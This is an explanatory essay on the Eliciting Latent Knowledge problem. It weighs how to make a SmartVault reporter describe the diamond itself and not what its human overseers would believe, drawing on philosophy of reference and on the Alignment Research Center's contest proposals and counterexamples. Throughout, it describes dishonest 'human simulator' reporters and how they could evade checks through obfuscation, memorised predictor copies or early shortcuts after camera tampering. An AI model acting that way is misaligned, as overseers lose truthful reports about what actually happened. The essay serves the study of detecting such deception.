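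A dishonest reporter could try to hide its dishonesty by learning where the human's model is wrong and adjusting its answers. Running the predictor on many inputs to find these errors would take a lot of compute, but the reporter might find them with a much smaller model. If the human's model has N nodes and the predictor's has a trillion times as many, a model with 2N nodes would take almost no compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call their case against the consistency check "very far from watertight".

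A further proposal in their report penalises reading variables that the predictor computes late, which makes it a restriction on the chain itself.

### Reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect the diamond by testing whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give meaningless answers if the predictor stored its information differently. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it gives plausible answers with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues propose penalising a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with.

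The penalty amounts to measuring the combined length of the predictor and the reporter. A dictionary that fits only one predictor already contains much of the information needed to describe that predictor, so the combined description does not have to include it twice. In practice, training would search for the simplest predictor that gives sensible results with the reporter, and the combined length would fall by the length of the predictor it found.

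The simulator can avoid the direct form of the penalty by storing a copy of the predictor. Before answering, it spot-checks the predictor against this copy and outputs nonsense if they differ. It then works with only one predictor, as the translator does, but its description has to include the copy. The table shows the combined lengths for two imaginary predictors, with a simulator of 10,000 bits and a translator of 40,000.

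| | Predictor of 50,000 bits | Predictor of 5,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor and simulator, with or without the copy | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Predictor and translator, if they share as much as possible | 50,000 | 40,000 |

The penalty works with the longer predictor, even though the simulator alone is only a quarter as long as the translator, but it fails with the shorter predictor. Even in the best case, the penalty selects the translator only if the translator is shorter than the simulator and the predictor combined.

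A predictor can have a short description and still take an enormous amount of computation to run. In the Game of Life, three rules govern every cell, however many cells there are, and a predictor built on low-level physics would apply the same few laws to every atom. The predictor's huge network of variables then makes translation long and slow, while its brief description keeps the memorised copy short. But a good predictor also needs information about how the world starts out, including what sort of people are in it, and this takes many bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work, because a simulator accounts for the human part of the world as well as a translator does, but they do not consider the question settled.

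Two entries in the prize contest proposed catching the memorising simulator by also penalising any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simulator could be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that it still runs but is hard to adapt. Converting it would then be as hard as learning a new simulator from scratch, and if simulation is much easier than translation, even the scrambled simulator would be easier than translation.

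### A reporter for each stage of the predictor

All these penalties compare complete reporters for a finished predictor. Several contestants suggested instead training a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalizing only the change from one reporter to the next. For the first predictor, direct translation may well have the lowest penalty. After that, extending the existing translator should have a lower penalty than replacing it with a simulator. If a simulator takes 10,000 bits and each extension takes 1,000, training would still favor the translator after 40 steps, when it has grown to 40,000 bits, though a reporter trained from scratch at that point would be a simulator. The Alignment Research Center links the idea to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest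 because doing so only ever takes small updates.

Its counterexample is a predictor that learns a second, different way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track cells and another might track gliders, the small patterns that travel across the grid, and there may be nothing halfway between the two. The predictor can still change smoothly by computing both forecasts and gradually giving more weight to the new one, but the translator can't, because it needs a complete second dictionary as soon as it has to cover the new method. If that dictionary takes 15,000 bits, adding a 10,000-bit human simulator takes fewer. The likely result is a mixed reporter that translates when the predictor stores its knowledge in the old form and simulates a human when the predictor uses the new form.

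A predictor that combined both methods might develop its own way to convert gliders into cells, and a reporter could use this to extend its dictionary gradually. But the Alignment Research Center thinks it easy to suppose that in the hard cases, where translation is more complex than either forecasting method, the predictor would gain more by spending the same bits on improving the new method. The new method would eventually replace the old one, and the reporter would then answer every question by simulation.

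## Whether the best explanation is the same as the best prediction

A defender of the causal-explanatory rule can object that the calculations so far have measured only prediction, while the rule asks for the best explanation of people's answers. Kripke and Putnam never claimed that a word refers to whatever best predicts when people say it. Leverrier's name "Neptune" refers to the planet, even though the figures in the observers' notebooks would have predicted the published orbital discrepancies better. Any error an observer made in writing down a figure carried over into the published discrepancies but had nothing to do with the planet.

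The defender then needs a sense of "explains" that picks out the planet, rather than the notebooks or the cloud of gas the planet formed from.

### Grice on seeing

Philosophers of perception faced this difficulty before Kripke wrote about names. H. P. Grice, in *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), examined the idea that seeing an object means having an impression that the object helped to cause. But every impression has many causes. When a man looks at his hand in daylight, the sun helps cause his impression, but he sees his hand, not the sun. Grice proposed that a person sees an object if it contributes to the impression in the same kind of way that a hand does when someone looks at it in good light, and he left it to specialists to find out what kind of way that is.

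He also described impressions that are correct by luck. A man may seem to see a clock on a shelf where there really is one, although someone is causing the impression by acting directly on his brain. Another seems to see a pillar in front of him, and there is one, but a mirror blocks his view of it and shows him a different pillar that looks the same. In the SmartVault, a thief might put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera and be caught before reaching the pedestal. The owners then correctly believe that the diamond is in the room, but the screen causes their belief, not the diamond.

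Grice's solution relies on examples, as labelling does. It helps only someone who can already tell which features of the examples make up the right "kind of way". A later philosopher, Dennis Stampe, tried to specify those features by appealing to normal conditions.

### Theories that do choose the best match

Not all causal theorists share the defender's view, since some philosophers of mind have tied reference to statistical fit. Their theories concern mental representations, such as whatever in a brain stands for dogs. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, Usher (2001) proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. In the calculation above, mutual information was higher for the belief than for the fact.

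In *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, Rupert (1999) argues that a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members cause it most efficiently. If horses have prompted 100 of someone's thoughts, and 45 of those thoughts included a certain term, horses have a success rate of 45% for that term. A cow on a dark night may occasionally prompt the thought "horse", but cows have a low success rate for it because they usually prompt other thoughts. Rupert applies this only to simple terms whose users have no intentions about what they refer to, such as an infant's early concept of an object. He also limits the candidates to natural kinds, which helps exclude retinal images and button presses. A rule for the SmartVault would need a similar restriction, but the predictor's variables are not labelled as natural kinds.

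Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that theories of this type imply that mental states represent causes too close to the brain, and that they cannot allow some kinds of frequent error. Their example is the drone fly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it resembles the honeybee. If the flies came to trigger the predator's "bee" state more reliably than bees do, then on these theories the state would represent flies. By the same reasoning, if a jeweller's fakes looked more like diamonds on camera than real diamonds do, "diamond" would refer to the fakes.

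In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober studied theories on which causes and probabilities alone determine what a belief is about. Such a theory should meet two requirements. First, it should allow a belief about dogs to be false when a distant fox causes it, instead of making it a true belief about "a dog or a distant fox". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and associate it with Jerry Fodor. Second, it should allow the belief to be about the dog and not the state of the retina, which comes later in the causal chain and screens off the dog from the belief. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some met the first requirement and some met the second, but none met both.

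Two of the eight theories show why. Under one, we choose the cause that makes the belief most probable. If we replace the belief with the labeller's answer, this becomes the predictive form of the causal-explanatory rule, which selects the link that screens off the others.

Under the other theory, the phrase refers instead to the cause that the answer makes most probable, which can favour the fact. Suppose the diamond is in the room in 999 cases out of 1,000 and the labeller is as reliable as in the worked example. Someone who hears "yes" can be 99.994% sure that the diamond is there, but only 99.95% sure that the labeller believes it, because she sometimes presses "yes" by mistake after wrongly concluding that the diamond has gone. However, "the diamond or a fake is on the pedestal" is even more probable, so the phrase would refer to that, and the owner who mistakes a fake for the diamond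 would once again have said something true.

### The qua problem

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called a related difficulty the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as". Someone who introduces a word by pointing at an echidna has also pointed at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. The word is supposed to cover everything with the same underlying nature as the sample, but the sample has several such natures. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, adds that people named the whole Moon even though, for most of history, they could see only one side of it. Devitt and Sterelny concluded that the speaker must also have some true description in mind, such as "that animal species".

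*Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms* (P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, 2000) turns this into a definition, which Schloeder quotes in full in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* A kind term comes with samples, foils (things the term does not cover) and a list of properties. Every sample has all the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The term refers to the things with the inner constitution that all the foils lack and that is part of the total cause of each property in each sample. For gold, the properties include being malleable and ductile, and the constitution is having atomic number 79.

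Stanford and Kitcher wrote their definition for kinds of thing, but it can be adapted to the SmartVault. The samples would be situations in which the owners say the diamond is in the room, and the foils would be situations in which they say it is not. The properties would be a diamond shape in the footage, a certain reading from a weight sensor under the pedestal, and no police report of a theft. The owners' belief is not a candidate because it doesn't cause any of these properties. The foils also rule out background causes like Grice's sun. The lights and the camera's power supply help cause the diamond shape, but they are also on when the pedestal is empty.

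This is the defender's best case, because it excludes the belief regardless of how well the belief predicts. Stanford and Kitcher ask what explains the features of the samples, not what explains people's remarks about them.

The definition is demanding, though. If the "diamond" in even one sample were fake, the samples would have no diamond in common. As Schloeder notes, Kripke allowed that the sample used to name gold could contain a little fool's gold, so a realistic version would have to tolerate impurities. The definition also requires that people can already describe the listed properties. Reinikainen asks where the first descriptions came from if naming something successfully always depends on a true description. He points out that children learn "dog" before "animal", and suggests that early speakers could likewise name kinds before they could describe them.

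His own account does not use descriptions. When a speaker points at a cat and names it, this is an effect of the cat's visible properties, such as its whiskers. Being a cat explains why these properties occur together, and he calls a property that explains many others in this way "super-explanatory". Being a mammal does not explain the whiskers, so the word refers to cats and not to mammals. The speaker's perception and belief come between the whiskers and the pointing in the causal chain, but they do not explain the whiskers, so the word would not refer to them either.

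*Is There a "Qua Problem" for a Purely Causal Account of Reference* (2021) argues that the problem Devitt and Sterelny set out in *Language and Reality* is an illusion. Devitt himself later wrote that it was not at bottom philosophical, though it might raise questions for psychology. If so, human minds settle on cats instead of mammals, and philosophers don't have to explain how. A reporter doesn't have a human mind's habits of classification, so its designers have to supply a substitute.

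### Proportionality and stability

Philosophers of science have proposed several criteria for a good explanation besides how probable it makes the thing it explains. Stephen Yablo, in *Mental Causation* (1992), argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, specific enough to bring it about but no more specific than necessary. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle, the triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one.

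Proportionality helps choose how detailed the cause should be. The position of every atom in the diamond is too specific to explain why the labeller said "yes", since she would have said it if the atoms had been arranged slightly differently. But she would also have said it if a good fake had been on the pedestal, so "something that looks like a diamond on camera is on the pedestal" is more proportional to her answer than the fact that a diamond is there. Her belief that a diamond is there is more proportional still, because she nearly always says "yes" when she believes this and rarely when she doesn't.

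James Woodward, in *Causation in Biology* (2010), emphasised stability, the extent to which a causal relationship would still hold if background conditions changed. The fact affects the answer only through the belief, so whatever breaks the link between belief and answer also breaks the route from the fact to the answer. But tampering or bad light can break the earlier links and leave the last one intact. Suppose the camera is accurate in 98% of circumstances, the labeller reads the footage correctly in 97% and she reports her belief in 99%. If these failures are unrelated, the whole route from fact to answer works in about 94% of circumstances.

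An owner who reaches into the vault and touches the diamond forms a belief before she speaks, just as she does when she relies on the camera. This is a problem for a defender who might reply that the fact keeps its influence when the camera is gone because people can find out about the diamond in other ways.

Proportionality and stability therefore both favour the belief, even though neither measures prediction. They favour it because the labeller's answer is still what is being explained.

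### Unification

Kitcher also argued that explaining means unifying, so a good explanation accounts for many different things with few assumptions. The fact has an advantage here because the diamond's presence or absence explains the footage, the weight reading and the police report as well as what people say. The labeller's belief explains only what she says and does. Her belief may predict the weight reading well, but it doesn't cause the reading.

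The advantage shows up even when measured in bits. The table uses the labeller from the worked example, with the diamond in the room half the time, a weight sensor that is right 99% of the time and a police report that is right 98% of the time. All errors are unrelated. The table gives the remaining uncertainty for someone who knows the fact, the belief or both. The totals are computed before rounding.

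| Known variable | Labeller's answer | Weight reading | Police report, once the weight reading is known | Total (bits per case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact W | 0.323 | 0.081 | 0.141 | 0.546 |
| Belief B | 0.081 | 0.323 | 0.175 | 0.579 |
| Both | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.141 | 0.303 |

If only the answers count, the belief leads by 0.243 bits. If the weight reading also counts, the two candidates tie exactly, and adding the police report puts the fact ahead by about 0.034 bits.

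Unification does help keep the fact in the predictor's model. The last row shows that a predictor that has to forecast all three records does much better with both variables than with either alone, so training strongly favors keeping both. The more varied the signals it has to forecast, the more accuracy it loses without W. This matters because a reporter can't translate something that the predictor doesn't represent.

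A predictor that keeps both variables still needs a rule for deciding which one the phrase "the diamond is in the room" refers to, so it doesn't follow that the phrase refers to W. The result in the table depends on which records the rule must explain. If a thousand more people watched the same footage, they would add a thousand records that the belief predicts better than the fact does. If the rule had to explain every signal in the building, the best single explanation might be whether the electricity was on, and every phrase would then refer to the electricity.

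Someone has to choose the records that bear on the diamond. The owners can list the weight sensor and the police report, and a programmer can identify those signals without translating anything, because they reach the predictor in a known format. The choice is still information that the labels do not contain. Fred Dretske later built a theory of content on this kind of convergence between separate routes.

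### Miasma and the poisoner

Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which people's explanation is wrong. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the overseers conclude that miasma was present. The researchers think the AI ought to agree, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a bioterrorist instead gets the guest list and poisons everyone on it, the overseers again conclude that miasma was present, but the researchers think the AI should not agree, because the poisoner has reproduced the pattern only "by coincidence". A human simulator would report miasma in both cases.

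On this account, the word refers to whatever produces the illnesses that people were trying to explain. What people say about the illnesses plays no part, so the word doesn't refer to their belief. It is harder to explain why the poisoner doesn't count as one of the things that produce the pattern of illnesses.

One answer is that the poisoner produces a slightly different pattern of illness from the virus. A guest on the list who stayed at home would be poisoned but would not catch flu, and a guest's family might catch flu without being poisoned. An AI that understood both causes could use these differences to tell them apart, even if no human had checked. But a patient poisoner could imitate these details too, and then only the history of the word "flu" distinguishes him from the virus. In Stanford and Kitcher's terms, the virus is common to the outbreaks from which people learned the word,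 and his victims do not have it.

Whether the new poisoning counts as miasma depends on what the samples contained. If some of the early outbreaks had been poisonings, their common cause would have been something broader, such as a harmful substance entering the body, and the new poisoning would count. Even if every sampled outbreak was viral, "a virus or an undetectable poison" was present in all of them. Foils could exclude that cause only if people had recognised some poisonings and refused to call them miasma, which they can't do for poisonings nobody has detected. The remaining reason to prefer the virus is that one mechanism is a better explanation than a list of alternatives. That is plausible for viruses, but it is a further assumption about explanation.

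Christiano and colleagues would not consider a failure to answer questions about miasma a compelling counterexample, because people's idea of miasma is too thin to make the right answer unambiguous. Their chair example is clearer, and it too involves explaining what people saw. An AI might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no objects that last from one minute to the next. If someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because its being the same chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If a stranger replaced the chair at 7:05 with one chosen to look identical, that explanation is false, and "yes" is the wrong answer.

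### What speakers intend

People who ask about the diamond intend to talk about something outside their heads. The owners could say so: "We mean the diamond itself, not our opinion of it." This is the kind of description that Devitt and Sterelny thought naming requires, and it would settle the matter between two human speakers. Brigandt (2004), in *Biological Kinds and the Causal Theory of Reference*, similarly argues that the purposes for which scientists use a concept help to determine its reference. The owners' purpose is to keep a diamond, and a collection of reassuring beliefs would not serve it. (Nicholas Shea's theory, which looks for the variable that explains successful action, develops a related thought.)

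The reporter receives the owners' intention as more words, and something still has to connect phrases like "the diamond itself" and "our opinion" to the predictor's variables. If the owners add their statement to the training data as a question and answer, the human simulator reproduces it perfectly. When asked whether it is reporting on the diamond or on a human's opinion of it, the simulator answers "the diamond", because a human would say that.

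The owners' intention affects the reporter only through the labels, the loss and whatever else the designers build in. A causal theorist can reply that the intention fixes what the owners' words refer to, whether or not anyone describes it. People referred to water before they had any theory of reference, and they did not first have to fix the reference of the word "cause". This may well be right about human speech, but it tells us only that the owners mean the diamond, which nobody in this dispute doubts. It doesn't make training produce a reporter that answers about the diamond.

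Designers can build in some of the intention without translating it. They know which of the predictor's outputs are footage, so they could require the referent to be a cause of the footage, which would exclude the human's belief. But the rule would still have to choose among the footage's causes. If the rule only has to explain the footage, the light entering the lens predicts it better than the diamond does, for the same reason that the belief predicted the answers better than the fact. If the diamond is gone and a screen in front of the camera shows an image of it, the light entering the lens can be exactly what it would have been if the diamond were there.

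A causal rule therefore selects the human simulator when people's answers are the only thing it has to explain. This is a theorem if "explains" means "predicts", and proportionality and stability give the same result. Unification avoids it, but only by giving the rule more to explain. Roche and Sober distinguish theories that use only causes and probabilities from theories that take some further input, and a causal rule has to be of the second kind to select the fact about the diamond.

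## Forbidding causal chains that run through the human

The simplest input to add to the causal rule is a list of things that a phrase may not refer to. If the list contains human mental states and everything they cause, it excludes the belief B and the answer A from the chain W → E → B → A. The owners know which signals are footage, so they can also list the evidence E, which leaves the fact W.

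But the rule's candidates also include every quantity a program can compute from the predictor's variables, and a list of links in the chain does not cover those.

### Arbital's ban

Arbital's page on pointing and fingers, the source of the strawberry example, suggests several remedies. Under conservatism, the AI plans events as similar as possible to the ones that people labelled positive. If every strawberry in training came from the same supermarket, the AI buys the same brand there. Conservatism limits what an AI does, so it doesn't help a reporter that has to answer questions about unfamiliar plans. Under ambiguity identification, the AI asks people in words whether they meant strawberries or things that make people think of strawberries. To ask this, it must already be able to express both concepts in human terms, which is what a reporter has to learn.

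The remedy that comes closest to restricting the causal chain is to forbid relations that pass through User2, the person who presses the button when she sees a strawberry. Programmers would need a learning algorithm that builds its causal model in a predictable form, so that they can give instructions about parts of it. They would tell it to learn a simple or direct relation between strawberries and button presses, and would rule out any relation that passes through its model of User2, or through the force on the button, as too complicated or too far downstream.

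On one reading, this ban leaves nothing to learn. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a definition by Judea Pearl to measure one variable's effect on another along chosen arrows only. We change the first variable, pass the change along the chosen arrows, and let every other arrow carry the value it would have had without the change. If we leave out the arrow into User2's belief and swap the strawberry for a scarf, her belief stays the same and she still presses the button. The strawberry's effect on the label along the remaining arrows is zero, because every route between them runs through her.

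The ban therefore has to apply to what the learned concept contains, not to how the labels were produced. The algorithm can include the fact that people usually press the button for strawberries, much as the fact hypothesis in the worked example included a 94.1% rate of answers matching the fact, but it must not model why people sometimes make mistakes.

### The belief under another name

Arbital raises the main objection to its own proposal. The best classifier of the labels passes through User2, so banning it may only lead a sufficiently advanced AI to the nearest classifier that the ban doesn't cover. The AI might reason about properties of the object on the pedestal so complicated that they contain an implicit model of User2's psychology.

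Suppose the SmartVault labeller always draws the same conclusion from the same footage. Then B = g(E), where g is the function that takes any footage and returns her conclusion. A program can compute g from the pixels without referring to a person. Hypnotising the labeller would change B but not g(E), so g(E) is not downstream of B. A rule that excludes B and everything downstream of it therefore still allows g(E), which predicts the answers exactly as well as B does.

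Excluding the footage and everything computed from it only moves the problem to an earlier point in the causal chain. The footage depends on the physical state S of the scene, which includes the diamond, the light, the camera and anything in front of the lens, so E = f(S) for some function f. This makes g(f(S)) a property of the scene. That property might be "things are arranged so that a diamond shape appears on camera", which is true when the robber's screen is up.

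If the labeller is less consistent, the copy is less accurate. In the worked example, she is wrong 5% of the time. In 4% of cases the light is bad and she always misreads the footage, and the other 1% are lapses that nothing on screen predicts. The copy, which reads the footage correctly and then reverses the result in bad light, leaves about 0.140 bits of uncertainty per label, compared with 0.081 for her actual belief and 0.323 for the fact. The ban therefore removes only about a quarter of the belief's lead over the fact. If the copy takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the fact, it overtakes the fact after about 5,500 labels, compared with 4,100 for the belief.

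Trainers could instead exclude any candidate whose values match B's, whatever its name. But if the labels contain no mistakes, W also matches B in every training case, so this rule would exclude the fact along with the copy.

Arbital thinks machine learning might still find a way round the objection and offers four suggestions:

- The algorithm might recognise when an upstream part of its model starts to contain descriptions that belong downstream. It would need a test for what belongs where.
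- Strong regularization might gather everything the algorithm infers about User2 into one place. This helps if the algorithm represents her as a person, but a rule about pixels need not look like an inference about anyone.
- Once the AI has learned "strawberry" well enough, programmers could allow the concept to become no more complex. This works only while the intended concept is simpler than the copy, and a human simulator can be simpler than a direct translator.
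- The AI's causal model might be too coarse to hide a complicated description in its strawberry part without people noticing as they monitor the learning.

The page also proposes a toy experiment in which a stand-in for User2 makes systematic mistakes and the AI can press a labelling button. To imitate an AI that grows more capable, the experiment would introduce new regularities in her behaviour, or new ways to manipulate the button, only in the test phase.

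Because a reporter can also build its own model of people, Christiano and colleagues avoid techniques that only stop it from reusing the predictor's.

### Which variables belong to the human

Applying the ban also requires finding how the predictor represents the labeller's belief. The predictor may represent her as a collection of atoms, or through correlations that no human has a word for. Finding what corresponds in the predictor to "the labeller thinks the diamond is in the room" is the same kind of task as finding what corresponds to "the diamond is in the room". The ban was supposed to help with this translation, but applying it requires translating "labeller" and "thinks" first.

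Trainers may be able to avoid part of this circularity, because the causal rule handles sentences about beliefs fairly well. If they ask the labeller what she thinks and collect her answers, her belief explains the answers better than the diamond does, and the belief is the right referent for those sentences. Trainers could find this variable, B, first and then exclude it when they interpret sentences about the diamond. They would need cases in which the two kinds of sentence get different answers, since a labeller who is never wrong says "I think it's there" exactly when she says "it's there". An owner who opens the vault and finds a fake can supply such a case, because she can report both what she thought and what was true. She can't do this for a fake that nobody discovers. Even if the procedure finds B, g(E) is still available as a referent for sentences about the diamond.

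Restricting causal paths can work well when the relevant variables are already identified. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* considers agents that have an incentive to manipulate a "delicate" part of their environment. The agent compares a candidate action with a baseline action in a simulation and counts only the effects that travel along approved paths. For the SmartVault, the approved path would run through the diamond, and the delicate part would be the camera. The simulation would put the diamond where the candidate plan leaves it and keep the camera as the baseline leaves it. If the plan lets a thief put up a screen and take the diamond, the simulated footage would show an empty pedestal. This calculation requires a causal model with separate, identified variables for the diamond and the camera.

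Even if we could identify the human's variables, a copy of the human's judgment would still be a problem. The evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe infers the evaluator's most probable verdict from its own observations, so it doesn't need to read the actual verdict.

In some networks the human's variables may be easy to spot. Christiano and colleagues consider the case where a single neuron represents the diamond's presence. People searching for it might find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron by mistake, but its relationships to other neurons could reveal the error. For example, a belief neuron should feed into forecasts of what people will say but have no direct influence on forecasts of the weight sensor. The researchers worry about predictors in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the whole network, where a reporter could more or less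 make up the structure people are looking for.

### A penalty on reading late variables

Christiano and colleagues also analysed penalising the reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. This restriction needs no list of human variables, because programmers can see the order of computation without understanding what any variable means. The forecast footage comes last, since the predictor needs no further computation once it has the footage. The human simulator depends on that final step, whereas the direct translator can read the diamond's position, which the predictor computes earlier.

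For each question, the reporter chooses which of the predictor's variables to read, and its penalty is the total computation needed to produce them. This resembles attaching a question-answering module to every layer of a neural network and preferring the modules on early layers. With this penalty alone, a reporter could read only the raw inputs, incur almost no penalty, and recompute everything else, so the penalty also includes the reporter's own computation.

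The pseudocode combines the two penalties. All the randomness in the predictor's account of a scene comes from a list of random numbers, and everything else is calculated from them. The reporter receives only the random numbers, the first part of the video and the actions, and is penalized for the time it takes to answer. To use a variable that comes late in the calculation, it has to compute all the steps that lead up to it.

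Suppose the predictor works through a ten-minute scene at 100 units of computation per minute. In minute 3, a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond. In minute 9, the screen may rip, which would reveal the theft to the owners. After 300 units, the translator can report that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to follow the scene for at least 900 units, because its answer depends on whether the screen rips.

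### The robber who tampers first

In a very large predictor, reading each additional variable takes a lot of computation. A reporter then does best to read the variables gradually from the beginning and answer once reading more would improve the answer too little to justify the computation. It can also search for grounds to answer early, perhaps using a faster, less accurate model of the scene. If reading the next variable takes enough computation, a long search is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of making that variable unnecessary.

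The intended reporter outputs "yes" once it infers that the diamond will be in the room. Christiano and colleagues describe a competing reporter that outputs "yes" once it infers either that the diamond will be there or that the human will believe it is. Because of the second condition, the competing reporter may output "yes" earlier than the intended one, but never later.

If the training labels contain no mistakes, the competitor's shortcut never produces a wrong answer in training, so training selects it if it is ever faster on the training data. Suppose a software fault freezes the picture in minute 2 of a quiet scene in which nobody approaches the vault. The owners will see the diamond and correctly say it is there. The competitor can answer in minute 2, while the intended reporter still has to rule out a theft in the remaining eight minutes. Because trainers keep only questions that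 people answer confidently, an even faster reporter could say "yes" once it found that people were very unlikely to become confident that the diamond was gone.

After training, a skilled robber tampers with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and he leaves no noticeable clue. He will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. When he tampers, it is not yet clear whether he will steal it, but it is clear that the owners won't believe he has. The competitor reads no further than the tampering and says that the diamond is safe.

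| Sequence of events | Units needed to settle the fact | Units needed to settle the owners' belief |
|---|---|---|
| Robber takes the diamond behind a screen in minute 3; the screen rips or holds in minute 9 | 300 | 900 |
| Robber tampers with the camera in minute 2; he takes or leaves the diamond in minute 8 | 800 | 200 |

B is downstream of W in the causal chain, but the predictor can forecast B without first forecasting W. The penalty measures how early an answer becomes available in the predictor's computation. Answers usually become available in causal order, but here they do not.

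The vault might also produce this kind of case by itself. Its search procedure looks for plans with good results, and this may be the only kind of tampering after which the reporter still outputs that the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the 2022 contest, listed this possibility among nine features of the world that had caused earlier strategies to fail. New proposals had to work in a world with all nine, or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

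### Limiting what the reporter can read

Several contestants, including Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton and Thane Ruthenis, proposed other ways to exploit the different needs of the two reporters. The simulator needs the observations, and the translator needs some of the intermediate results that lead to them.

In some versions the reporter chooses which variables to read and is penalized for how many it reads. In others it is penalized if a second model, called a reconstructor, can predict the footage from those variables. The Alignment Research Center gave a counterexample with the same structure as the robber who tampers first. Predicting what people will believe sometimes takes a smaller or less heavily penalized set of variables than finding out what is true. For example, a reporter that has established that the robber left no clue can infer that the owners will be satisfied, without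 the details of light and shadow that a reconstructor would need to predict the footage.

Trainers could instead give the reporter a small fixed set of variables for each question. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells near a certain place at a certain time. But a predictor might not store its information in predictable places. It might keep a list of claims in an internal language, where a claim's position depends on the order in which the predictor derived the claims. A fixed set might then contain nothing relevant to the question. Trainers would have to let the reporter choose the variables again, which brings back the previous counterexample.

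Another idea is to train many reporters, each on a random subset of the variables, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. The Alignment Research Center replied that if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, almost every subset that allows translation will also allow simulation.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the translator needs 40 particular variables, while the simulator can recover what it needs from any one of ten separate pairs of variables. If each variable has a 90% chance of being in a subset, a given pair is incomplete 19% of the time, and all ten are incomplete about six times in 100 million. Nearly every subset that allows translation therefore allows simulation too. If each variable has a 50% chance, all ten pairs are incomplete about 6% of the time, but only about one subset in a trillion contains all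 40 variables the translator needs. More careful choices of which variables to omit might do better, though the Center thinks the same counterexample applies.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and another entrant using the name "P", proposed passing the predictor's state through a compressor before the reporter sees it. The compressor reads the whole state and produces a summary sufficient to answer a large set of questions. Training keeps the summary as small as possible, or penalizes it if a reconstructor can recover the footage from it. The summary is meant to contain the answers but too little information to work out what a person watching the video would think.

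The Alignment Research Center's counterexample puts the simulator inside the compressor. The compressor works out what a person would conclude from the footage, expresses this as a probability for each possible combination of answers, and encodes the result as briefly as possible. The summary contains only information that follows from the answers, and it includes the person's mistakes. It can also be shorter than any summary that supports translation, because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

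It is unclear whether any compressor could do this calculation. The simplest method goes through every possible world, and even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations of answers. The counterexample works only if a compressor can approximate the best encoding with little computation, which the Center calls a further pessimistic assumption. In practice, the Center expects the best compressor to use something like translation in some places and something like simulation in others.

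### Reporters that don't help to predict people

Another group of entries proposed detecting the simulator by its usefulness for predicting people. Trainers could give the reporter's internal activity to an auxiliary model that predicts human behaviour, or measure how much they would have to change the reporter for it to predict people well. They could also compare the reporter's structure with that of a model known to predict people.

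Calvin McCarter called his version "mind-blindness". He would train one model to predict how a person would answer and explain questions about what people believe. A detector would then try to infer that model's internal activity from the reporter's. He would train the reporter both to answer questions about the world correctly and to make the detector fail. McCarter argued that a deceptive reporter could easily keep its knowledge out of its answers, and perhaps out of its weights, but would find it harder to simulate a person on a real input without leaving traces in its activity. He said he had not fully analysed whether the proposal survived the known counterexamples.

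The penalty also affects honest reporters, because the diamond's location is good evidence of where people think it is. In the worked example, the fact supplies about 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to specify the labeller's belief, and the whole bit if the labels contain no mistakes. The Alignment Research Center notes that these proposals therefore need to define predicting people in a way that distinguishes it from reporting well. Trainers could test predictions of what people say when they are uncertain, which the training data leaves out, or of how uncertain people say they are.

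Its counterexample is again the obfuscated simulator, which is scrambled to make it hard to adapt. Many experts think indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique, is possible, and it would make a reporter useless for almost anything except running it unchanged. Simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals. A scrambled simulator could answer the training questions perfectly but do badly on the extra tests of human prediction.

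### What the counterexamples leave standing

The Alignment Research Center rejects a strategy once it can describe one coherent world in which the strategy fails, even if that world is unlikely. Some of these worlds are less likely than others. The obfuscated simulator needs only the assumption, already among the contest's nine features, that simulation can take less computation than translation by any margin. Mind-blindness and similar proposals therefore received at most an honorable mention. The compression proposals won prizes because the Center had to add an assumption to defeat them. Someone who cares more about likely predictors than about the worst possible one has some reason to try compression first.

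In the tamper-first counterexample, the competing reporter still has to find out where the diamond is whenever its shortcut doesn't apply. Christiano and colleagues hope that such a reporter would contain a direct translator, mixed with shortcuts that people could remove. If people knew the shortcuts in advance, they could supply them, search for the translator that scores best when combined with them, and then use the translator alone.

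Since they won't know the shortcuts, Christiano and colleagues suggest imitative generalization, which searches for information that helps people do a task themselves. People with AI assistance would try to answer the training questions with as little computation as possible, using whatever translation rules and shortcuts the search provided. Later they would use the same information to answer as well as they could, without trying to save computation. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for typical bad reporters to contain a translator. People would also need the information in a form they could use, so the method may take more resources than ordinary training.

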